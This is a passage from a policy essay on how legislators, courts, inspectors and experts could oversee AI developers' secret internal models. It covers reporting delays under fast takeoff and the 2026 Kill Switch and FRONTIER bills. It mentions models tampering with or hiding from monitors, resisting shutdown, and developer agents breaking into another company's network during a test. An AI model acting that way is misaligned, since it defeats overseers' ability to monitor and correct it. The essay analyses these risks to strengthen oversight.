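The comparison favors splitting the work between experts and legislators. Experts should judge whether a test was sound, since that takes technical knowledge that elected office doesn't provide. How much danger the country should accept in return for faster research is a political question that engineers have no special right to settle, so legislators should decide it.

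Secrecy also makes it harder for overseers to get outside expertise. Congress gets help from think tanks and interest groups in most policy areas, but not on intelligence, according to the political science site Good Authority. A cleared body overseeing AI would have the same problem, because it couldn't show a puzzling test result to a university researcher and ask what it meant.

The risk of leaks probably deserves less weight than overseen organizations tend to give it. Edward Snowden worked for an NSA contractor, not for an oversight committee or the surveillance court. The commercial risk is more serious with AI, because an expert who moves to a competitor takes useful knowledge with them even if they copy no files.

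### Why legislators rarely become experts

The political scientist Amy Zegart's *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* draws on interviews with more than 80 current and former intelligence officials, legislators and congressional staff. Nearly all thought oversight was bad and getting worse. Zegart mainly blames weak electoral incentives. Few people choose a candidate based on intelligence policy, members can't discuss their secret work with constituents, and no district depends on spying as Iowa depends on farming. Michael Hayden, the former CIA director, said that no member "ever gets a bridge built or a road paved" by serving on an intelligence committee.

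Members therefore have little reason to learn a difficult subject, and few know it beforehand. Only two of the 535 members of the Congress that took office in 2009 had worked in an intelligence agency. By contrast, at least a third of the members of the armed services committees typically had military experience. Bob Graham, the former Senate committee chairman, said that learning the basics usually took half of a member's eight-year term on the committee. The Senate dropped its limit on committee terms in 2005, but the House kept one. From 1975 to 2008, 15 percent of the Senate committee's members served on it for ten years or more, compared with 30 percent on Armed Services. In the House, the figures were 5 and 32 percent.

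Supporters of term limits usually argue that the limits prevent capture. Zegart replies that Congress doesn't apply this reasoning to the armed services committees, and suspects that members like the limits because they can soon move to committees that do more for their voters. She may be right about the motive, but capture is a real danger. Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy knew their subject well and became promoters of it.

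The intelligence committees were also less active by the usual measures. In 2005 the House committee held 23 hearings, including secret ones, while Foreign Affairs held 104. Zegart admits that such counts miss a lot, since staff do much of their work by telephone and an agency may drop a plan because it fears a hearing. The counts are also more than two decades old. But one staff member estimated that fewer than half of members came in to read the classified material, which is hard to explain by work that the counts missed.

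Even well-informed members could have less power than other committees. The Senate Intelligence Committee voted twice, with support from both parties, to cancel a secret satellite program whose cost had reportedly grown from $5 billion to $9.5 billion. The appropriations committees overruled it. Zegart found that intelligence officials often went directly to the appropriators, who could give them more money and had less time to question them.

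AI changes some of these incentives. Voters use it every day, companies lobby about it openly, and places with many developers and data centers have a stake in it. Legislators are therefore more likely to want the job, though some will want it to promote a local industry. They are also likely to fight over it.

In late November 2026, House Republicans left the Intelligence Committee out of a closed briefing with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and included only the Foreign Affairs Committee and the select committee on China (Solender and Curi, 2026, *House Dems fume as GOP cuts Intel panel out of Jensen*). Jim Himes, the Intelligence Committee's senior Democrat, blamed its Republican chairman, Rick Crawford. Himes argued that the committee's regular intelligence briefings made it "uniquely positioned" to ask how Nvidia's best chips had ended up in China. He had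 a good point, because members who know what the spy agencies have found can check an executive's answers against those findings.

Democrats will control the House from January, and their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, is creating a select committee on AI. Solender and Curi expect that existing committees may be reluctant to give up power to it. But some overlap between committees is useful. The Federation of American Scientists' *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence is Broken* noted in 2006 that the Senate Intelligence Committee had held no public hearings on the NSA's warrantless wiretapping, while the Judiciary Committee had held several.

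### The experts Congress gave up

Congress could make up for its members' inexperience by hiring people who know more. For two decades it had an Office of Technology Assessment, whose scientists and engineers studied new technologies for committees of both chambers. In a 1988 report on the "Star Wars" missile defense plan, the office warned of a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically in its first use in war, because nobody could test its software realistically beforehand. A committee overseeing internal AI models would need that kind of judgment. Republicans stopped funding the office after they won control of Congress, and it closed in 1995. The Federation of American Scientists, which keeps the office's archive, describes a proposal to revive it.

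The Senate Intelligence Committee's full-time staff fell from 40 in 1977 to 34 in 2007, according to Zegart, while the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee grew by 59 percent. The House Intelligence Committee's staff grew but remained smaller than those of the House Armed Services and Banking committees.

Congress also has the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whose auditors examine most of the federal government. But the intelligence agencies and the Justice Department kept GAO from auditing the CIA and many other agencies for more than 40 years. At the time of Zegart's essay, about 1,000 GAO employees had top secret clearances, but only 73 could see the most sensitive intelligence. A 2010 bill let the Director of National Intelligence decide GAO's role, so the head of the agencies being overseen could choose how much they were audited.

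An agency can resist audits of work that auditors once reviewed if that work is later counted as intelligence. GAO had reviewed some of the FBI's counterterrorism programs before 2004. Congress then reorganized the intelligence agencies, and the government began counting those counterterrorism positions as part of the intelligence budget. The Federation of American Scientists reported that when GAO proposed another review in 2009, the FBI refused parts of it, arguing that they would now be intelligence oversight. The NSA could make the same argument if GAO tried to examine the NSA's reviews of AI models.

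### Officials whom the President can fire

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute have shown that officials can be skilled and quick, but officials work for a government that may not want to hear what they find. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's 2014 report on the NSA's telephone program was much tougher than anything from the intelligence committees, but the board later lost its ability to act within days of a new President taking office.

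In January 2025, President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members without accusing them of any wrongdoing, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. One of them, Edward Felten, was a computer scientist. That left one active member, a Republican, according to Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*, so the five-seat board had no quorum.

Felten and another removed member, Travis LeBlanc, sued. Reggie Walton, the judge who had dealt with the NSA's false reports to the surveillance court in 2009, ruled in May 2025 that the removals were unlawful. He wrote that an unlimited power to fire members would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*.

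On July 1, the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended Walton's order during the government's appeal. It thought the government would probably win because the law creating the board did not clearly limit the President's power to remove members. The court later paused the appeal to await a Supreme Court decision about a different agency (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*).

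The Supreme Court decided that other case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, on June 29, 2026. It voted six to three to strike down a law that let the President fire members of the Federal Trade Commission only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can probably now fire members of dozens of similar agencies without giving a reason. The privacy board's case was still open in mid-November, when James (2026) argued for the two members' side in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

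Under the decision, the more power Congress gives an executive board over AI companies, the less it can protect the board's members from the President. According to the Supreme Court, an agency uses executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties, for example by issuing binding rules or suing them. The privacy board only examines and advises the government, so its members can argue that the ruling doesn't cover them. Members of a board that could order a developer to shut down a model would have a much weaker argument.

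Congress has partial remedies. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a supermajority vote, so that a board with seats for both parties could not act without at least one minority-party member. Congress could also require a quorum, but a President who wants less oversight could then keep the board from acting by leaving seats empty.

Inspectors general, like the one whose review led the CIA to suspend its interrogation techniques in 2004, can also be fired. Trump fired inspectors general, among many other officials, in the first year of his second term, according to The Washington Times (2025).

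### What judges can decide after hearing one side

A President cannot fire a federal judge, but courts normally rely on two opposing parties to challenge each other's evidence. If only the government or only a developer appears, a judge can still check whether an application contains everything the law requires, whether the facts in it would meet the legal standard if they were true, and whether the permission requested is broader than its purpose requires. The judge can also attach conditions and demand sworn statements. Discovering that the facts are wrong is much harder when nobody present has a reason to dispute them.

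Suppose a law required a judge's approval before a developer could use a powerful model internally. The judge could tell if the application lacked a required test, but would find it much harder to decide whether the model was likely to sabotage its monitors, because the only witnesses who had studied the model would work for the developer.

Judges can review a decision to restrict a model more effectively than a decision to approve one, because a developer facing restrictions has a strong reason to contest the government's evidence. If an overseer approves a dangerous model, neither the government nor the developer will object. Courts are therefore likely to protect companies from harsh overseers better than they protect the public from lenient ones. A security-cleared advocate could argue against approval, as advisers to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court sometimes argue against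 government requests, but would need to examine the model as well as the documents about it.

Judges cannot always make their findings public either. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (October 2026), Laperruque accused the Trump administration of misusing a surveillance law and then illegally concealing a court's criticism. The privacy group EPIC sued over a surveillance ruling that was 72 days overdue for release, according to PPC Land's *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*.

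### A small pool of experts

Experts can spot technical problems that politicians and judges miss, but few people have worked on the most advanced models, and most of them work for developers. As a result, the same small groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, repeatedly serve as outside reviewers.

People also move between AI companies and the bodies that oversee them. Collin Burns, who briefly directed CAISI, came from Anthropic. A former employee may still own shares in the company, and a reviewer who hopes for a job there has a reason to stay on good terms with it. These ties are more likely to affect close calls, such as whether to describe a flaw as serious or minor, than to make a reviewer lie.

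Strict rules would reduce these conflicts but shrink the pool of reviewers. Reviewers could sell their shares, disclose job offers and avoid reviewing any company that had employed them in the past two years. But someone who had spent those two years away from AI development might know only systems that developers had since replaced. Letting recent employees of one company review another would be more practical, though the company under review might reasonably worry about its trade secrets.

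Expertise also does not give experts the authority to make decisions. The scientists who advised against developing the hydrogen bomb in 1949 knew more about it than almost anyone, but they had no vote on whether to develop it.

### What a reviewer has to be able to do

A security clearance shows that the government trusts someone with secrets, not that they can judge whether an AI test is sound. Suppose a developer reports that an internal model never tampered with its monitors in 200 test runs. A competent reviewer would ask whether the model could tell it was being tested, whether it had a realistic chance to tamper, and whether the same test would catch a model deliberately trained to tamper.

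The reviewer would also know that 200 clean runs do not rule out occasional tampering. If the model tampers in a fraction *p* of runs, independently each time, the chance of seeing no tampering in 200 runs is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. When *p* is 1.5 percent, that chance is about 5 percent, so the test cannot confidently rule out a rate just below 1.5 percent. At that rate, a model that carries out 10,000 similar tasks a day would tamper almost 150 times a day.

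Reading a developer's records takes technical knowledge. Training records can show what the developer rewarded the model for and when it saved each version. Usage records can show who ran which version, with what permissions and for how long. By comparing the two, a reviewer might discover that the developer had tested a version saved on May 3 while its researchers were using one saved on May 20, after further training.

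The hardest skill is noticing missing evidence. If the developer numbered its test runs from 1 to 240 but reported on only 200, the reviewer should ask about the other 40. The explanation may be innocent, such as a crashed computer. A reviewer who had never run such tests might not know that the numbers should match. Similarly, a Dutch panel without a technical member might not have noticed that a hacking request left out some risks.

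Few people can do all of this, so a cleared body needs a team. Researchers who evaluate models understand test design, engineers who have trained large models can read the records, and auditors and accident investigators are used to looking for gaps in a file.

### Staff, panels and AI tools

Permanent staff are the best basis for such a team. They can compare a company's latest account with what it said six months ago, and they don't need a new clearance for every review. The obstacle is that developers can pay far more than Congress normally does. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could set its experts' salaries, and an AI committee would need at least the same freedom.

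A cleared outside panel would cost less and bring in people with more recent experience. It works best for a narrow question, such as whether a test of biological knowledge is valid. But part-time members who keep their other jobs have more conflicts of interest, and they usually see only what someone has prepared for them.

Neither staff nor panels could read everything, so they would need AI tools. The best tool for reading a developer's logs may be a model made by that developer, like the one METR used to study the Hugging Face attack, but such a tool might share the faults of the model under review.

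A competitor's model would avoid some of this, but the developer would object to its logs going through a competitor's computers. Overseers could instead run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on machines they control. It might be less capable than the model under review and miss subtle misconduct.

Overseers should test any tool that reviews logs before relying on it. They could plant 50 fake incidents in a set of ordinary logs and count how many it reported. If it found 45, they would know that it missed about a tenth of incidents of that kind. The result would be a weaker guide to how well the tool finds incidents that the model under review had deliberately disguised, so people would still have to read a random sample of the logs it marked as harmless. Two unrelated models could also check each other's work, with staff looking into every disagreement.

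### Combining overseers

The most promising combination is a permanent expert inspectorate that reports to legislators. The inspectors would find out what a model had done and how well the company controlled it, and the legislators would decide which risks were acceptable and whether to change the law. Zegart observes that briefings are only as good as the questions members ask. Inspectors could suggest better questions and check the answers.

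The inspectors would need a legal right to enter a developer's offices and copy its records. GAO's experience suggests that the law should name both the AI companies and the NSA's model reviews, so that nobody can keep inspectors out of a program by calling it intelligence. One committee should have clear responsibility, with members who stay long enough to learn the subject. The inspectors' reports should go directly to that committee, without edits by the developer or the White House. The minority party should also be able to order an inspection, since a majority from the President's party may not want one.

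If the inspectorate belonged to Congress, as GAO does, the President could not dismiss its staff. But the inspectorate could not order a developer to stop using a model, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress may not give executive powers to an officer it can remove. An executive agency would have to issue that order, and the developer could challenge it in court.

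An inspectorate inside the executive branch could itself have the power to stop a model. But the President could replace its staff more easily, so the law should require it to send every serious finding to Congress at the same time as to its own superiors. Legislators would then have the report even if the President later fired the inspectors.

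## How fast overseers could act and what they could stop

An expert inspectorate could find a serious problem, report it to Congress the same day, and still be too late. Whether the report comes in time depends largely on how quickly the models are changing and what anyone has the power to do about the finding.

### What a delay hides

In a fast takeoff, AI speeds up AI research so much that years of ordinary progress take months or less. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by METR, describes this possibility and notes that AI developers already treat it as something to monitor. A fast takeoff would be a problem for overseers because their legal deadlines are set in calendar days, however much AI advances in that time.

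If progress runs *m* times faster than before, a reporting delay of *T* days leaves overseers unaware of what would have been *mT* days of progress at the earlier pace. At *m* = 10, a developer that reports every 90 days can make 900 days' worth of progress, or about two and a half years' worth, between reports.

| Delay | Ordinary progress hidden at *m* = 2 | At *m* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days, a typical deadline for reporting an incident | 6 days | 1 month |
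| 30 days, the longest government review under the June 2026 order | 2 months | 10 months |
| 90 days, a quarterly report | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| 1 year, a federal budget | 2 years | 10 years |

The delay is often longer than the reporting interval. If a company takes 30 days to write up each quarter, its overseers' most recent information is 120 days old just before the next report arrives.

The formula also treats *m* as constant, although it would rise during a takeoff. If *m* climbed steadily from 2 to 10 during a quarter, it would average 6, and the overseers would end up about a year and a half behind. The formula measures how much progress they would miss, but not how dangerous that progress would be. Two years of progress might produce only a better coding assistant or the first model that can reliably hide from its monitors.

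Computing power limits how large *m* can get. Suppose researchers spend half a project writing code and half waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding ten times faster but the experiments take as long as before, the project still takes 55 percent of the original time, so *m* is only about 1.8. OpenAI expects something like this in its own research, where the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of people's time and computing power may become a tighter limit.

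### How fast research is moving now

The most detailed outside estimate of how much faster a developer is improving its models comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, until October 29, 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main calculation gave a figure of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that METR guessed AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current speedup. But other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure for all developers together was only 1.4.

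Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers catch up. A cleared oversight body would need to see that evidence.

OpenAI's figures from November 2026 measure only how often its agents finish a research task without help. OpenAI estimates that in October they completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. These percentages don't translate directly into a value for *m*, because a lab can automate many tasks and still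 have to wait for the rest.

Some forecasters expect *m* to rise quickly. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

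Others think these extrapolations rely too much on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with data from real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the lengths estimated from METR's tests were 33 times those supported by OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those supported by Google's. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. They release software moderately faster, but it is unclear whether their users are better off. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that AI is improving AI but doubts that this will lead to a fast takeoff.

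These doubts weaken the case for *m* = 10 more than the case for *m* = 2, because METR's estimate describes progress that has already happened. It seems reasonable to design oversight now for twice the old pace and to check whether each deadline would still work at ten times the old pace.

### When overseers should hear

Fixed reporting dates are easy to enforce because everyone can tell when a report is late. But to keep overseers from falling more than 90 days of ordinary progress behind, a developer would have to report every 45 days if progress were twice as fast as usual (*m* = 2) and every nine days if it were ten times as fast (*m* = 10). California's quarterly summaries are already too infrequent to meet that limit at the pace METR estimated at Anthropic.

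A law could instead require a report whenever a model reaches a certain capability. Overseers would then be told when they need to know, provided that someone notices the model has reached the threshold and admits it. Anthropic's safety policy has such a threshold, which the company crosses if AI is plausibly making its progress twice as fast as before. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and added that the company might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

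Anthropic's public statement was defensible, since its estimate of 1.97 was below the threshold of two and the company thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. But readers could not tell from the statement how close the company was to the threshold. In early November, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment, thought the company had already crossed it.

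METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had crossed an early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. METR published this view on November 5, 113 days later. If progress were twice as fast as before, that delay would cover more than seven months of progress at the old pace. A better rule would require developers to report when they can no longer rule out having crossed a threshold, and let overseers do their own calculation.

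With continuous access, inspectors would not have to wait for a report. They could see a new model's test scores the morning the scores came in, and could notice a worrying trend before it reached any threshold. They would still need time to understand what they saw. If they took ten days to confirm that a result was real, *T* would be ten days. They would also need enough staff to keep up with research that runs day and night.

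The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House, combines all of these approaches. Large developers would normally send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months. They would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. The very largest developers would also hire a licensed private verifier, who could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. If a new capability invalidated the verifier's last favorable report, the verifier would have seven days to tell the department. Officials would therefore not depend on the quarterly summaries for urgent news.

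### From a private objection to a halt

The fastest remedy is a call to the company's chief executive, which a cleared official can make within minutes of seeing an alarming result. It is also the weakest, because its effect depends on what the official could do next. When the administration asked AI companies in 2026 to pause their codebreaking research, the companies knew that it could force a model offline. They might not act on a request from a legislator who lacked that power.

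Congress's main formal control over covert action is its power to withhold funds. The intelligence committees have a right to be told about an operation but cannot veto it, and under the *Chadha* decision Congress could not simply give them that power. To ban an operation, Congress has to pass a law, as it did in 1976 for covert military aid to factions in Angola's civil war.

The Boland Amendments show how an administration can get around a funding ban. They limited aid to the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and were named after Edward Boland, the House Intelligence Committee's chairman. The strictest, in October 1984, barred the CIA, the Defense Department and any other agency involved in intelligence from spending money to support the contras' military operations.

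Staff of the National Security Council, which advises the President, kept the rebels supplied anyway. Oliver North, a Marine officer on the staff, helped arrange money for them from private donors and foreign governments, and gave them some of the profits from secret arms sales to Iran. A lawyer for a White House intelligence board advised that the ban didn't apply to the council's staff. When the House committee asked in 1985 about press reports, Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, denied that the staff had broken the law. He later pleaded guilty to withholding information from Congress.

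The scheme, known as Iran–Contra, became public in late 1986, after Nicaragua shot down a supply plane and a Lebanese magazine revealed the arms sales. Congress had passed the strictest ban two years earlier. The ban failed because the operation no longer depended on money Congress controlled, and because the people running it misled the committee that was supposed to enforce the ban.

A private AI developer is in a stronger position than North was, because it doesn't need appropriations. Congress could cut off the company's government contracts, but most of a leading developer's money comes from customers and investors.

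Overseers with a right to publish could warn the public, but the Senate's procedure for publishing classified information is slow. Under Senate Resolution 400, which created the Senate Intelligence Committee, the committee's vote and the President's objection can each take five days, and closed debate in the full Senate can then continue through its ninth day in session. The whole process could take about a month, or longer if there were a recess.

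The House's similar procedure has worked faster when the President agreed. On January 29, 2018, the House Intelligence Committee voted to release a Republican memo criticizing FBI surveillance, and the public could read it four days later. The committee voted to release the Democrats' reply on February 5, but President Trump objected, and a redacted version did not come out until February 24. Overseers could reduce the delay by preparing a short public warning about an AI model in advance, leaving out technical details useful to a competitor or attacker.

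A judge can issue a temporary order within hours, but someone has to bring the case. A legislator who has seen a secret model usually could not bring one. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled that six members of Congress could not challenge a law solely on the ground that it reduced their power as legislators. The Frontier Act would, however, let the Attorney General ask a court to enforce developers' duty to report. Even a court with clear authority may take weeks if the facts are complicated. The surveillance court learned in January 2009 that the NSA was breaking its rules but did not restrict the agency's searches until March.

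Under prior approval, by contrast, the model waits if the overseer is slow. This protects the public from a busy or timid overseer, but it puts great pressure on the overseer to say yes. At *m* = 10, a developer loses 70 days of ordinary progress during a week's review. A company that updates its internal models daily could not work this way unless each approval covered a range of versions, such as every version with the same permissions and below a certain score on research tasks. The Dutch are moving some checks into the operation itself for similar reasons.

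A halt order can address problems that nobody foresaw when approving a model, but work continues until someone issues the order. An overseer's hesitation therefore benefits the developer, whereas it holds the developer up if work needs prior approval. A system that combined both powers would thus be less vulnerable to delay than one that used either alone.

### The two 2026 bills

Two House bills would create a halt power. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on July 23, 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Frontier Act was introduced the same day and was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's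 *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Both bills will expire in early January unless Congress passes them.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Frontier Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who could order a halt | The Homeland Security Secretary | The Commerce Secretary |
| On what evidence | A "covered incident" has occurred | A catastrophe is present or impending |
| What the order could stop | Running a model, or access to it | Development, release or internal use |
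| For how long | No expiry date | 45 days at first, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
| Appeal | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days | Hearing and decision within 30 days of a request; federal court after a final order |
| Maximum civil penalty for defying it | $20 million a day | $10 million a day |

The Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary act only after a covered incident, which need not be a disaster. Covered incidents include a model causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage, but also a model interfering with a shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from a monitor. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, so a minor incident might justify slowing a model down but not switching it off.

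The bill is weaker on secret models. It covers only companies that offer the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it the year before. A developer that kept its only powerful model to itself would be exempt. If it also sold a public model, its lawyers could argue that the secret one wasn't covered, because the bill refers to making "such technology" available. Homeland Security could perhaps fix this, since the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

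The bill also excludes anything that happens during "structured testing". OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test, so the company could claim the exclusion. The government would have a good case that a test is no longer in a controlled environment once the agents have broken into another company's network. But the two sides might spend days arguing while the agents kept running.

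The Frontier Act explicitly covers internal use. The Commerce Secretary could act before any harm occurred, but only after finding an imminent risk that a model would materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve one of several listed dangers, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis posted on an online forum, calls the proposal mainly a visibility bill with "a big stick attached".

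Neither bill would let officials stop research merely because it was accelerating. The Frontier Act would also apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The department could raise that threshold but not lower it, even if better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

A halt aimed at one model may not slow a company much. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI reported in September that the affected research used 59 percent less computing power on Astra-class models over the following week, but that about 85 percent of the freed computing power went to other models. An order under the Frontier Act would also cover modified versions of the halted model and later models that learned substantially from its outputs. Researchers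 could still move to an unrelated model unless the Secretary named that one too.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the Frontier Act would be the only way any federal official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This would limit improvised measures like the June suspension of Anthropic's models, though officials could still act on other grounds.

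### Stopping too soon or too late

Officials can err by stopping a harmless model or by waiting until a dangerous one has done its damage. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *L* the loss a halt would prevent, and *C* the cost of stopping a harmless model. If we ignore the cost of a justified halt, stopping is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*).

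Suppose a mistaken halt would cost $1 billion and a catastrophe $50 billion. Officials should then order a halt if the chance of catastrophe is above about 2 percent. But at that threshold, 49 out of 50 halts would be false alarms. Companies would soon resent the overseers and might tell them less, and the overseers might grow reluctant to order halts.

The harm from a mistaken shutdown depends on how the model is used. Turning off a public model can cut off hospitals or network defenders that rely on it, which is why the Kill Switch Act requires officials to consider disruption to critical infrastructure. Stopping a purely internal model mostly hurts the developer, although it may also interrupt useful safety research.

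Faster research makes both errors more damaging. At *m* = 10, a company halted for 45 days loses 450 days of ordinary progress while its competitors keep working. A halt that applied to all the leading developers would be easier to accept. Kahn reported that in September OpenAI's chief scientist expressed hope that AI companies would voluntarily slow down, and Brinsa notes that Anthropic's chief executive also called for an industry slowdown. But an American order would not bind Chinese developers.

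Short pauses that expire unless officials confirm them are a good compromise. If keeping a pause short reduces the cost of an unnecessary one from $1 billion to $100 million, the chance of catastrophe needed to justify it falls from about 2 percent to 0.2 percent. Officials can act on a credible warning and use the time to test the model. They must justify continuing the pause past its expiry date, so the company does not have to prove that its model is safe.

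The Frontier Act follows this approach. The Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days on a preliminary judgment, without advance notice if the danger was too urgent. The company would have ten days to request a hearing and could see the information behind the order. The Secretary would then have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide, and would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. If both sides used all their time, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. The Secretary could not renew the provisional order on the same facts.

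The deadline on a pause protects the developer reasonably well, though in most cases the developer could not go to court until there was a final order. But an understaffed department might miss the deadline and let a dangerous model restart by default. A pause should therefore give testers immediate access to the model and its logs, so that they don't spend the first two weeks negotiating for it.

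The bill does much less about a Secretary who fails to act. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days of issuing an order, but would not have to report a referral that did not lead to one. If every referral also went to a cleared committee at the same time, legislators could ask within days why the model was still running.

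## Whether secret oversight checks or legitimizes

Secret oversight can restrain a company or make it look legitimate. A legislator who asks why a dangerous model is still running might get the company to shut it down. Or the legislator might accept the company's explanation, and the company could then tell everyone else that Congress had looked into the matter.

### Two hypotheses

A cleared oversight body acts as a check if it changes conduct that would otherwise have continued. It legitimizes conduct if people accept the conduct more readily because it is overseen, which requires no change in the conduct itself. Timing is therefore the best way to tell the two apart. If overseers mainly check, conduct should change soon after they learn about it, even if the public doesn't know. If they mainly legitimize, the conduct should continue until outsiders find out, and its defenders can then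 be expected to point out that the overseers knew.

President Bush defended the NSA's warrantless wiretapping partly by pointing out that he had briefed the Gang of Eight more than 12 times, according to E-International Relations. President Obama later made a similar argument, citing approval by all three branches of government. Frequent briefings mean that some legislators knew about the wiretapping, but they aren't evidence that those legislators changed it.

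A secret oversight body can both check a program and legitimize it. A judge who narrows a surveillance program before approving it has changed the program and also made it easier to defend. The added public confidence is deserved if the judge fixed the program's most important problems, but it becomes a problem when people are more reassured by the approval than the judge's changes justify.

### Who found the problem, and who already knew

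| Case | Who first exposed it | Did a cleared body already know? | What that body did | How long correction took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA domestic spying | *New York Times*, 1974 | Yes, at least one House member from 1973 | Kept it secret | Senate inquiry one month after the story |
| Secret aid to the contras | Nicaragua, by shooting down a supply plane in 1986 | No | Asked in 1985 and got a false denial | Two years after Congress banned the aid |
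| CIA interrogations | The press | Partly, some leaders from 2002 | Opposed an inquiry, then began one in 2009 | Five years from the first briefing to the last use |
| NSA warrantless wiretapping | *New York Times*, 2005 | Yes, some leaders from 2001 | Objected privately, if at all | Five years until the secret court took over |
| NSA collection of phone records | Edward Snowden, 2013 | Yes, the court and the committees | Approved and renewed it | Nine years from court approval to the law ending it |
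| NSA searches for unapproved numbers | Justice Department lawyers, 2009 | No | Court restricted the searches | Two months after the court learned |
| MI5's handling of data | MI5, 2019 | No | Commissioner imposed conditions | Five weeks after MI5 reported it |
| AI research on codebreaking | The companies, 2026 | No | Administration asked for a pause | Months at most, if every company complied |

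Lucien Nedzi was the House member in the first case. In 1973 the CIA collected its employees' reports of activities that might have exceeded its legal authority in a file known as the "Family Jewels". The agency's director, William Colby, briefed Nedzi on the file that year, according to *Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress* (Nedal and Schramm, 2025). The House later chose Nedzi to lead its investigation of the agency. When the *New York Times* revealed the briefing, members of his own party questioned whether he could do the job, and the House replaced his committee.

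The table supports both hypotheses. When the NSA's searches and MI5's data handling came to light, overseers imposed new limits within weeks. But committee leaders knew about the wiretapping for four years, and the program continued. The secret court also kept renewing the NSA's collection of phone records, so oversight by judges can legitimize a program too.

The type of problem seems to matter more. The NSA's searches and MI5's data handling were rule violations that nobody wanted to defend, whereas the interrogations and the wiretapping were policies a President wanted to keep. In these cases, cleared overseers never ended a policy of that second kind before the public found out about it. The pause in codebreaking research isn't an exception, because the administration wanted the pause. A cleared AI body might therefore deal well with a developer that had broken an agreed rule, but poorly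 with a White House that had decided a risky model was worth having.

### What the public record leaves out

These cases are not a fair sample, because a failure may leak, while a problem that overseers prevent in secret usually leaves no public record. Suppose a committee sees 20 dangerous plans in a decade and stops 15, and three of the five that go ahead become public. Outsiders will see three failures and no successes. They will see the same record from a committee that stops none of its 20 plans if only three of them leak.

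The best way around this is to count every decision a body makes, including the routine ones. For example, the American surveillance court's figures on the applications it modified show work that would not appear in a list of scandals. Such counts don't show how serious the changes were, and they leave out any plan that an agency dropped before seeking approval.

### Whether having to report deters

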